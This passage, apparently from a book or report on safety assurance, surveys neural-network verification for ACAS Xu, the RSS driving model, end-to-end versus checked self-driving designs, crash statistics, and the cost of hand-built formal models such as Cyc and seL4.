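ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes up more than two gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the intruder's distance and direction, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

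*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal units that compute max(0, *x*). A unit is active and outputs *x* when *x* is positive, and is inactive and outputs zero when *x* is negative. For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

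To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, and at first allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then fixes these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into separate active and inactive cases only when repeated fixes fail. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

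| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3.5 hours |
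| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the network advises "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues also proved three other properties, each for a single network, in 6 to 50 hours. They later judged the 35 failures acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy with the table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The program used rounded arithmetic, so even its proofs were not completely rigorous.

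These properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Genin, Papusha and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that it is harder to prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice never collides, because the effects of successive decisions add up. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with safe regions like those for ACAS X. Researchers later tried this on networks trained from a simplified table and found thousands of cases of unsafe advice.

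Genin and colleagues count about 50 verified safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which are now a standard benchmark for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks. Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, roughly an eighth as many as the runway classifier described earlier, so verifiers can handle larger networks than they could in 2017.

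### Why a crude model was enough

The method depended on having few variables. Adding five more variables with 20 values each would increase the table from 8.7 million states to about 28 trillion, and a calculation that took a minute would take at least six years on the same processor. Engineers can sometimes avoid this growth by splitting a problem into parts, as they did for the horizontal and vertical motion of aircraft. A household robot may have to track hundreds of objects that affect one another, which makes such a split much harder.

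The dynamics are also well known. A climbing aircraft follows simple equations, and the model's errors have only about 40 seconds to build up, compared with ten days in a weather forecast. The system can choose from only 16 vertical advisories, besides "clear of conflict", or from five horizontal ones, so engineers can work out a safe region for each. An AI that writes text or code has far too many possible actions for engineers to do the same.

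Aircraft also cooperate. They broadcast their altitude, and two aircraft with TCAS exchange messages so that they don't both climb. Neither pilot is trying to cause a collision. Fraudsters and hackers, by contrast, will look for whatever a system's model leaves out.

Regulators require evidence before airlines can use a new system. The FAA paid for both the design and the proofs of ACAS X, and the system's specification was simple enough to write in one line. Governments could legally require similar evidence for AI in other fields, but those fields would still lack the necessary equations and a precise definition of harm.

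Even in aviation, engineers have to limit the behaviour their models allow. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos rejected systems that alert whenever any possible manoeuvre could lead to a collision, because too many alerts cause pilots to ignore them and can send aircraft towards third parties. Similarly, in the proofs with a five-second reaction time, allowing the pilot to accelerate at up to half of gravity before responding, instead of hardly at all, raised the number of states with no provably safe advisory from 11.0 to 13.5 billion. ACAS X therefore chooses its advice using probabilities, and Jeannin and colleagues checked that advice against worst cases.

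## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the move to end-to-end driving

Cars pass within a metre or two of each other, while aircraft can stay kilometres apart, so a car that allowed for everything other drivers could physically do would be unable to drive in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a hand-written safety model that requires a car to allow for only some of those actions. All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. Since then, much of the industry has moved from hand-written driving software to neural networks, and Tesla's head of AI has cited the bitter lesson as one reason.

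### Rules about blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to prove that an automated car will never cause a collision. They didn't try to prove that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway has no way to ensure that none of them will hit it.

They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case. RSS turns one interpretation of it into formulas, based on five rules:

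1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The model specifies when a situation counts as dangerous and what the car must then do, called the *proper response*. If every driver kept to the model's assumptions and responded properly, there would be no collisions. When a collision happens, the driver who failed to respond properly is to blame.

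Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted these definitions to match human judgements of fault and still let the car drive normally. For example, a very cautious rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust would stop it from ever changing lanes in heavy traffic.

They also wanted a definition that a computer could check quickly. In RSS the car considers each neighbouring vehicle separately, calculates an upper limit on its own acceleration for each one, and obeys the lowest limit. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and the proof would need to consider all the vehicles together.

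### The safe following distance

The simplest case is one car following another. The rear car travels at speed *v*₁ and the front car at *v*₂. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, at *b*_max. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b*_min or harder until it stops.

During the response time, the rear car covers at most *v*₁ *ρ* + *a* *ρ*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *a* *ρ*. Braking from that speed takes another (*v*₁ + *a* *ρ*)²/(2 *b*_min). Meanwhile the front car travels *v*₂²/(2 *b*_max) before it stops. The gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, because once the rear car is the faster of the two it stays faster. The rear car therefore needs a distance of at least

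*d* = *v*₁ *ρ* + *a* *ρ*²/2 + (*v*₁ + *a* *ρ*)²/(2 *b*_min) − *v*₂²/(2 *b*_max)

or zero if this is negative. When the gap falls below *d*, the proper response is to brake at *b*_min or harder, after at most *ρ* seconds, until the gap is safe again.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 3 metres per second squared. If the rear car can count on braking at only 4 and the front car might brake at 8, the distance is

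15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

If the rear car can also count on braking at 8, the third term falls to 62.0 and the distance to about 21 metres.

| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m |
| 8 m/s² | no limit | 77 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 139 m |

If cars are five metres long, each lane could carry about 1,200 cars an hour with 83-metre gaps and about 4,200 with 21-metre gaps. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000, so the longer gap would cause long queues, while the shorter one would leave spare capacity. Other drivers would also keep moving into an 83-metre gap, and the automated car would have to drop back each time.

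Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off. A higher *b*_max makes the model true of more situations but makes the car more defensive, and with no limit the car has to treat every car in front as if it were standing still. They thought regulators should choose the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. The trade-off is a small example of premise 3 of the bitter lesson objection. Engineers can ease it in this case, since better brakes and faster responses shorten the distance without weakening the guarantee.

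### The machine-checked proof

The 2017 paper proved its result by hand, using induction over time. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a later version of the theorem prover used for ACAS X. In their model, both cars may accelerate or brake freely within their limits while the gap is safe. Once it isn't, the rear car must make its proper response. The cars then move according to standard equations of motion, and the cycle repeats any number of times.

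The proof depends on finding a condition that every cycle preserves. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the positions of the two cars, the condition is

*x*₁ + *v*₁²/(2 *b*_min) ≤ *x*₂ + *v*₂²/(2 *b*_max)

which means that the rear car could always stop before reaching the place where the front car would stop. (The theorem requires *b*_min to be strictly below *b*_max, so the 21-metre example needs a value just under 8.) Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the distance is the shortest possible. If the cars start even slightly closer, some behaviour the model allows leads to a collision. They proved both results for cars driving towards each other too, in which case both have to brake.

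The theorem covers every controller that stays within the limits, including a neural network. Engineers who apply it to a real car need to know whether the car is behaving as the model assumes, so Strauss and Mitsch generated a runtime monitor from the model. In one simulated test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one step too long and hit the car in front. The monitor raised an alarm early enough that the proper response would have prevented the crash.

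Their proof leaves out sideways movement, so it doesn't cover lane changes. The sideways case is harder because a car can drift left and then right without stopping, whereas it has to stop before it can reverse. The model also ignores tyre friction, which would have made the equations of motion much harder to reason about.

Even a complete proof would depend on its assumptions about other drivers. Suppose the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, far faster than any brakes could stop it. An automated car 21 metres behind needs more than 70 metres to stop, so it crashes. The theorem remains true because the front car exceeded *b*_max. Under RSS the automated car is not at fault, but its passengers could still be hurt.

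The formula also needs the other car's position and speed, which usually come from learned perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using separate sensing systems that can each detect an object without the other. If two systems each fail once in about 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This would make testing feasible, because engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 30,000 hours from recorded data. But the calculation depends on the failures being independent, and heavy snow can impair cameras and laser sensors at the same time.

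### RSS in standards and regulation

Mobileye still uses RSS. The company wrote in Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) that the model contains safety principles that "don't need to be learned".

RSS also influenced IEEE 2846, an international standard published in 2022. The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that any safety model for automated driving has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't require RSS, and it doesn't set values for the assumptions, although those values determine whether the safe distance is 21 metres or 83.

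United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, does set numbers. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The regulation thus assumes that the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. This isn't the RSS formula, but it rests on the same idea, that a few agreed assumptions can separate the crashes a car must prevent from those it can't.

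### Tesla's case for end-to-end driving

In 2021 most self-driving systems used machine learning to perceive the road and predict what other people would do, but still planned their own movements with hand-written rules. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) argued that these rules would not scale. It proposed training the whole system as one network on large amounts of human driving, and testing it in a learned simulator.

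Several companies have since adopted end-to-end driving. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the British company Wayve trained a single transformer for the entire driving task, and Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design. A program called ALVINN had already used a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images in the late 1980s.

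Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, explained the company's reasons for using end-to-end networks in a post on X on 25 October 2025. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces the post in translation. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's driving software. Elluswamy wrote that, among other advantages, end-to-end networks scale better and are on the right side of the bitter lesson.

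Elluswamy's examples are more persuasive than the slogan. In one, a car must either drive through a large puddle or cross into the oncoming lane, where no traffic is visible. Programmers would struggle to write a rule for this choice, but a person looking at the scene can make it easily. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him calling such choices "mini-trolley problems" and reports his view that a network can learn human values from human driving.

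In another example, some chickens want to cross the road and some geese are content to stay put. If one module detects animals and another plans the route, engineers have to decide in advance what information the first passes to the second. A list of animal positions leaves out what the animals intend to do. A single network can pass on whatever information turns out to be useful.

Elluswamy also said that the network could easily learn false correlations, because it has to turn about two billion inputs, from thirty seconds of camera images, sound, maps and motion data, into two outputs, steering and acceleration. Tesla addresses this by selecting the most informative data from its fleet, which produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day.

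These arguments are about task performance, and most of them don't conflict with RSS, which has no rules for puddles or geese. RSS limits what a car may do in certain situations and leaves every other choice to the driver, human or learned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately made RSS independent of how engineers build the driving system.

The conflict is sharper over how to test the network. Tesla evaluates new versions in a learned simulator, which generates the view from every camera on the car after each action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driver. A simulator might predict one driving policy's crash rate almost perfectly and still be wrong about a new policy. The new policy might, very occasionally, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may never have modelled their reaction. MuZero's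 learned models had a similar weakness with unfamiliar actions.

### Replies from Mobileye and GM

Mobileye's founder Amnon Shashua and chief technology officer Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who both helped develop RSS, have been among the main critics of pure end-to-end driving, and their company sells the alternative. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) called pure end-to-end driving neither necessary nor sufficient. They objected partly on the grounds that society should have a say in how cars trade safety against usefulness. A car that drives slowly past parked vehicles is safer if a child runs out, but it holds up everybody behind it. Regulators could set this trade-off in a hand-written rule, but it's hard to see how they would do so in a neural network.

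A year later, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) restated the dispute in statistical terms. *Autonomous decisions* divides a learned system's error into bias and variance. Bias is error that remains because the system's design can't represent everything that matters. For example, a planner that receives only a list of objects can't respond to anything the list leaves out. Variance is error from fitting the particular training examples too closely. An end-to-end network has little bias but high variance, which its supporters hope to reduce with more data. A system of separate parts has some bias but needs much less data for each part.

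Sutton would expect the first approach to win eventually, because data and computation keep growing. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz replied that "eventually" might be too long. Mobileye's target for a car that needs no supervision was one critical failure in 10 million hours. Public data on the version of Tesla's software current in spring 2024 suggested about one critical intervention every 300 miles, or roughly every 10 hours. (Tesla has released new versions since, so the comparison is out of date.)

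Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz then imagined a system that fails once in a million hours and has to become ten times better. Its failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours, so engineers have to find and fix 900 of them. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day will encounter about one of these situations a day, and they concluded that the job would take around three years.

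This is too optimistic even on its own assumptions, because failures get rarer as engineers fix them. Each situation turns up about once in 1,000 days, so finding 90% of them takes 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300 days, more than six years. On the other hand, 500 years of driving per day is about 4.4 million hours, and if the software were in control for all of it, the search would take less than a year and a half. Fixing one situation might also fix others like it. As Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admitted, nobody knows how the rare cases are distributed.

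They also doubted that end-to-end systems are free of hand-written knowledge. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those examples from its training data. This moved human judgement from the driving code to the code that selects the data, where mistakes may be harder to find. They saw no reason for a system to learn what can be calculated exactly, such as stopping distance.

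They prefer compound AI, which combines several learned and hand-written parts. General Motors now advocates a version of it. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system that is trained end to end but also produces a readable list of objects and a map. Guardrails based on physics, the drivable space and safety margins then act on the planned path. Agarwal directs onboard autonomy at GM, and the article, like Mobileye's, promotes the company's own design and includes no test results. Agarwal usefully points out that adding guardrails to a pure end-to-end network makes it safer, but engineers still can't easily find out why the network chose a bad path.

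### Learned drivers with a separate check

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs robotaxis with no one at the wheel, using a driving system that is largely learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends a few large models over many small ones, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determines what matters. This agrees with Sutton's bitter lesson. But Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving, and it checks every path the system generates before the car follows it.

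Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how end-to-end training and explicit safety checks fit together. The learned parts exchange information in a form no person can read, which lets the company train them as a whole. They also produce explicit descriptions of objects, their properties and the layout of the road, which a separate validation layer on board uses to check the car's planned path. If the network produced only steering commands, a checker could not use its output to tell whether the car was keeping a safe following distance.

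According to the 2026 account, the layer applies hard limits based on physics and traffic law and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. So the limits may be explicit, but the component that applies them is at least partly learned.

The chip company Nvidia comes closer to one. The product brief for its safety system Halos (NVIDIA, 2025) includes a diagram of a conventional modular system beside the end-to-end network, with a fallback plan and safety guardrails. The first car to use the combination is the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In its announcement, Nvidia describes an end-to-end system that does the core driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reports a speech in which Nvidia's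 chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that an evaluator hands control to the simpler system if its confidence in the network's plan is too low.

| Company | What drives | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Learned models trained together | Separate layer that tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, itself partly learned |
| Nvidia, in the Mercedes CLA | End-to-end network | Conventional system in parallel, with an evaluator that can switch to it |
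| Mobileye | Several learned and hand-written parts | RSS |
| GM (design described in 2026) | Network trained end to end, with readable objects and maps | Guardrails on physics, drivable space and safety margins |

The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a person must still supervise it, which provides a further check. Elluswamy's post does not mention a separate checker at Tesla. It describes how the network can produce three-dimensional reconstructions and explanations in words, which help engineers find faults but don't stop the car from following a bad plan.

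Mobileye has published its rules and a proof that a car following them won't cause a collision, as long as the model's assumptions hold. Waymo, Nvidia and GM include no such proof in their descriptions of their checkers. Still, these checkers resemble the gatekeeper that Dalrymple wants for advanced AI. Companies have largely accepted the bitter lesson for the driver but kept some explicit rules in the checker. Waymo's description suggests that checkers are starting to use learning too.

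Waymo has an interest in this conclusion too. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong. Waymo has not released the test results that outsiders would need to judge its claim.

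### A planning contest and self-play

Public tests of planning give some independent evidence. In 2023 the robotaxi company Motional held a contest on nuPlan, its collection of recorded city driving. Entrants received the positions of other road users, so the contest tested planning rather than perception. In the main tests, a simulator carried out each planner's decisions and scored the resulting drive on collisions, progress and comfort.

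A team from the University of Tübingen won the contest with a mostly rule-based planner. The planner, described in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three lane positions. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that other road users keep a constant speed, and picks the highest-scoring one. This small hand-written world model with a search beat networks trained on many hours of human driving. The team added a small network only to adjust the later part of the path, because another part of the contest rewarded predicting what the human driver had done.

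The Tübingen rules kept their lead for about a year. In 2024 *PLUTO* presented the first learned planner to score higher than them when its decisions controlled the car. But the planner used a hand-written step that simulated the network's candidate paths and helped choose among them, and without that step it scored lower than the rules. Learned planners have improved since, so the contest is poor evidence that rules are better in the long run. It does suggest that a simple forward simulation helps a learned planner, much as search helped chess programs.

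*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy that a group at Apple trained without any human driving data. Copies of the policy drove among one another in a fast simulator for 1.6 billion kilometres. The policy then beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks, including nuPlan. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

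This result fits Sutton's view even better than Tesla's approach, since he prefers learning from experience to copying people. But, as with AlphaZero and the racing drones, people wrote the simulator in which the policy learned. The policy also received exact positions instead of camera images. 17.5 years is about 153,000 hours, roughly 1/65 of Mobileye's target, although the two use different definitions of failure.

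### Crash statistics as assurance

Regulators and passengers can also judge a car by its record. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) compares Waymo's cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Over more than 170 million miles with no human driver, up to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 82% to 83% fewer crashes that caused any injury or set off an airbag. These are Waymo's own figures, but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance.

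Counting crashes requires neither a world model nor an understanding of the network. The count includes failures of perception, planning and brakes, as well as the behaviour of real drivers, whereas an RSS proof covers only what its assumptions cover. Most passengers would reasonably prefer a 92% reduction in serious crashes to a proof about following distances.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called this kind of evidence "naive at best" in 2017. They took the human rate of fatal accidents as one in a million hours and showed that a million hours without one proves little. If a car has probability *p* of a fatal accident in each hour, its chance of driving 1/*p* hours without any is

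(1 − *p*)^(1/*p*) ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 37%

so a car exactly as dangerous as a human would often pass. At 30 miles an hour, a million hours is 30 million miles. Waymo has now driven more than six times as far, which they evidently did not expect to be practical.

However, deaths are still too rare to support a firm conclusion. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, fewer than the 2017 paper assumed. Human drivers would cause about 2.5 deaths over 200 million miles, and a car no safer than a human driver would have roughly an 8% chance of causing none. The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but doesn't show how large it would be.

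Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that society would demand a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their estimate for human drivers. Testing whether a car meets that standard would take at least 30 billion miles. A fleet that drove ten million miles a week would need 58 years, and strictly the count should start again whenever engineers change the planning software. In practice, companies update their software often and assume that the new version is at least as safe, an assumption they support with simulation and further tests. Their mileage statistics therefore cover several versions of the software, not just the current one.

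Low average crash rates have not settled whether the public trusts self-driving cars either. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that Waymo published more about its design after its cars were involved in several incidents in which pets died. People wanted to know how the cars make decisions as well as how often they crash.

Waymo's record also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the validation layer. The company could run the same driver in simulation with and without the layer and publish the difference. Until someone does this, the crash figures support combining a learned driver with a separate check, but they don't show that the check is necessary.

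Counting crashes is a workable test of car safety because most crashes are minor and there are enough of them to compare. Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned with AI systems whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe. Nobody can wait for those systems to accumulate the equivalent of 200 million miles of driving, so the evidence for their safety has to come from something other than counting past disasters.

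## What large hand-built models cost to build and maintain

RSS fits on a few pages because it covers only a few situations on the road. A formal model of a hospital or a city would be far longer, and someone would have to keep it up to date. The bitter lesson objection is partly about this labour. People write about as fast as they did forty years ago, while computation has become much cheaper, so methods that depend on people writing models should fall further behind every year.

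### Cyc and the price of common sense

The best-known attempt to write down general knowledge by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense by stating it in formal logic. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's knowledge. For example, in a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff wrote this down in logic, generalised it as far as it stayed true (animals have heads) and added related facts, such as that a horse keeps the same head all its life. They checked every rule by hand.

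Cyc's staff saved a great deal of work by writing general rules. They would have needed about a hundred million separate rules to state that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they entered the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Even so, progress was slow. Lenat's article *CYC* reported in 1995 that a hundred person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten rules. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about seven dollars a rule. Each person produced about 10,000 rules a year in the first decade and about 15,000 a year after that. The comparison is rough because some rules are much harder to write than others, but a gain of about 50% over nearly three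 decades is tiny compared with the fall in the cost of computation. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, because their work was less coherent and they had more layers of management.

Cyc did support a business. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes a profitable company of 54 employees that earned about half its income from the US government and the rest from other firms, mostly by helping users search several databases with one query. Lenat admitted that perhaps only half the funding advanced the real goal. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the system spotted a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed two people had once sat next to each other. But Liu found no evidence of the general intelligence Lenat had hoped for. *Building Trustworthy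 AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests its secrecy may be one reason.

Drawing conclusions from Cyc's knowledge base was also difficult. Its language could express almost anything people say, but a general theorem prover for that language was far too slow. The staff wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, often after asking human experts how they solved a problem quickly. They eventually switched the general prover off, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Ammann's plan to use one common language for world models could meet the same difficulty, although AI agents would search for the proofs.

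Cyc is good evidence for the objection as it applies to common sense, but weaker evidence about models for safety proofs, because it was not designed to support such proofs. Most of its rules are true only by default, so even flawless reasoning from them gives a strong argument, not a proof. Cyc also cost a small fraction as much as the Large Hadron Collider, Dalrymple's yardstick for a world model. But the project's experience with larger teams suggests that more money would not have bought proportionally more knowledge.

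### Climate and epidemic simulators

Climate models have done much better scientifically, and they have grown enormously. Easterbrook (2012) reports that the British Met Office's Unified Model and a leading American model each had close to a million lines of code, about ten times as many as fifteen years earlier. *Low defect density implies climate code less not more reliable* (2012) gives similar figures for the Unified Model, which grew from 100,000 lines to more than 800,000, an average of nearly 50,000 a year, not counting replaced lines. The article points out that a program would not have needed to grow like this if it only solved the equations of fluid flow on a rotating sphere.

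Modelling groups responded by creating jobs for specialist programmers, who look after the software's infrastructure and quality. Easterbrook's blog post *Growth of code complexity* (2009) contrasts the Met Office code with commercial programs that did not sustain such growth. It suggests that the Met Office sustained it because subject experts wrote the code themselves and chose what to work on. If so, large hand-built models are feasible, but they depend on subject experts who can also write the code, and few people can do both.

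Cheaper computation can also create work for people, who have to redesign old programs that can't make use of faster machines. The Unified Model was almost 25 years old when *Gung Ho* (Ford, Glover and colleagues, 2015) presented a new code design for the next generation of supercomputers.

It is also hard to tell whether such a program is correct. Programmers have found few faults per line in climate models, but *Low defect density implies climate code less not more reliable* argues that this may be a bad sign. Nobody knows exactly what a climate model should output, so a serious fault could go unnoticed if the results look about right.

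In 2020, results from an epidemic simulator built by a team at Imperial College London helped persuade British politicians to order a lockdown. Software engineers publicly criticized the simulator's code, calling it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Chawla (2020) in *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts*. The programmer John Carmack, who helped a little with the code before its release, described the original as a single file of 15,000 lines that people had worked on for a decade (his posts are reproduced in the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*).

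Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then independently reproduced the results of the team's March report using a rewritten version of the simulator, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* reports that a team in Edinburgh re-analysed the projections and also expected at least 200,000 British deaths under any of the proposed milder measures without an effective vaccination programme.

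The main results could therefore be reproduced despite the mess. But as Chawla notes, Eglen did not review the simulation's scientific accuracy. Rerunning a program with the same assumptions about how often people meet gives no evidence that those assumptions are right.

### Proving a small program correct

Formal proof can remove some of this doubt, but it takes a lot of work. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart). Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, proved that the C code does what a formal specification requires. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the group had verified 7,500, and the proof has 200,000 lines. The project took about 25 person-years, or about one person-year for every 350 lines of C. That total includes the design of the kernel, new research and new tools, so a second kernel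 would have taken less work.

Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, a computer scientist's account of two decades in the field, reports that one new feature later required about a person-year of re-verification. Other types of processor also need further proofs. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that engineers had finished the security proofs for 64-bit Arm chips, which establish that a program running on the kernel can't access another program's information without authorisation. Work on a variant of the kernel has partly depended on donations. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation thanks a donor for paying for one stage and asks for money to finish the rest.

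An operating system kernel should be easy to model because its designers decide how it behaves. A hospital has no such designers, so a model of one also has to be updated as staff, drugs and habits change.

### Why costs grow faster than size

A model with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might affect each other. Ten parts have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to find out which do. Sea ice, for example, belongs with the ocean in some respects but not in others, and climate models handle it differently. One American model treats it as a separate component, a French one includes it in the ocean, and another American one passes everything that enters or leaves the ocean through the ice component, even where there is no ice.

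Proofs show a similar pattern. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. If a statement of length *s* needs a proof of *k s*² lines, doubling the statement quadruples the proof. Splitting it into *m* equal parts that do not depend on each other would reduce the total to

*m* × *k*(*s*/*m*)² = *k s*²/*m*

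so ten independent parts would need only a tenth of the work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe one way to keep costs down, which is to generate code and its proof together. But Donaldson quotes the seL4 team's experience that the interfaces between parts are "rarely small or stable". When an interface changes, people have to repair the proofs on both sides of it.

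Engineers at Amazon found that a minor and apparently unrelated change sometimes made automatic checkers reject code they had previously verified, because the checkers' search methods are sensitive to how the problem is written. This became worse as the program grew, and eventually delayed releases.

Staff turnover adds to the cost of any large model, since the people who understand its assumptions eventually leave. No one on the seL4 team could keep the whole proof in their head. A newcomer who introduces an error into a climate model may never know, but a formal proof gives some protection because anyone who breaks it will find out when the computer rechecks it. Rechecking won't reveal that an assumption about the world is outdated, however.

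### The cost of learned models

Learned models are also expensive. Only a few companies can afford to train the leading language models, and they soon replace each one. Smaller models need upkeep too. ECMWF had to retrain its learned weather model after upgrading its physical one. Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, so testers can't check only the part that somebody edited.

A general language model can be used for many subjects after a single training run, so its developer can spread the cost of training over millions of customers. It can help with both horses and operating system verification, whereas Cyc's rules about horses are of little use to anyone who wants to verify an operating system. Someone who uses a language model to write a formal model pays only for that use. Learned models can now do much of the writing that made formal models so expensive, which changes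 the argument about labour.

### What AI has made cheaper

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) has the most detailed cost record. The two researchers verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching with 6,657 lines of code, and AI agents wrote the proofs. The work took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, they spent less than a person-year. They found 11 bugs in the kernel, several of which could crash it.

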